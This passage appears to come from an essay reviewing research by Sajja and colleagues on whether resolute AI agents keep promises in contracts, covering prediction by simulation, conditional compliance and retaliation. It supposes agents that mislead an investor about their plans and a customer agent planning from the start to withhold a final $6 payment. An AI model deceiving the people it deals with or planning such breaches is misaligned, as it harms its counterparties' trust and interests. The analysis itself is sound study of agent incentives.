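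Sajja and colleagues answer that others may be able to predict an agent's plan from its past conduct, or by simulating it if both are AI agents. If the prediction is reliable enough, an agent cannot get the investment and then keep the returns, because the investor would have foreseen this and not invested. This is a good reason for a developer to build an agent that keeps its promises. But the answer relies on making the agent's later choice predictable, much as programs that read each other's code do. It gives an agent that has misled the investor about its plan no reason to share.

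An agent that kept every promise unconditionally would also be open to exploitation. Sajja and colleagues therefore prove a second result, in which the resolute agent plans to comply only if the other side does. Both comply if the other side can see this plan and would lose more from retaliation than it could gain from a breach.

Even then, resolute choice does not rule out small breaches. It works because the other side would refuse to sign if it foresaw a breach, but the other side would refuse only if the breach left it worse off than no deal. In the sample catering contract, the last payment is $6. A supplier that expects to earn more than $6 from the whole contract would sign even if it knew the customer would never make that payment. Retaliation cannot deter the customer either, because all the food has already arrived. A resolute customer could therefore plan from the start to withhold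 the $6. Sajja and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest that preventing such breaches may require repeated dealing or other outside incentives.
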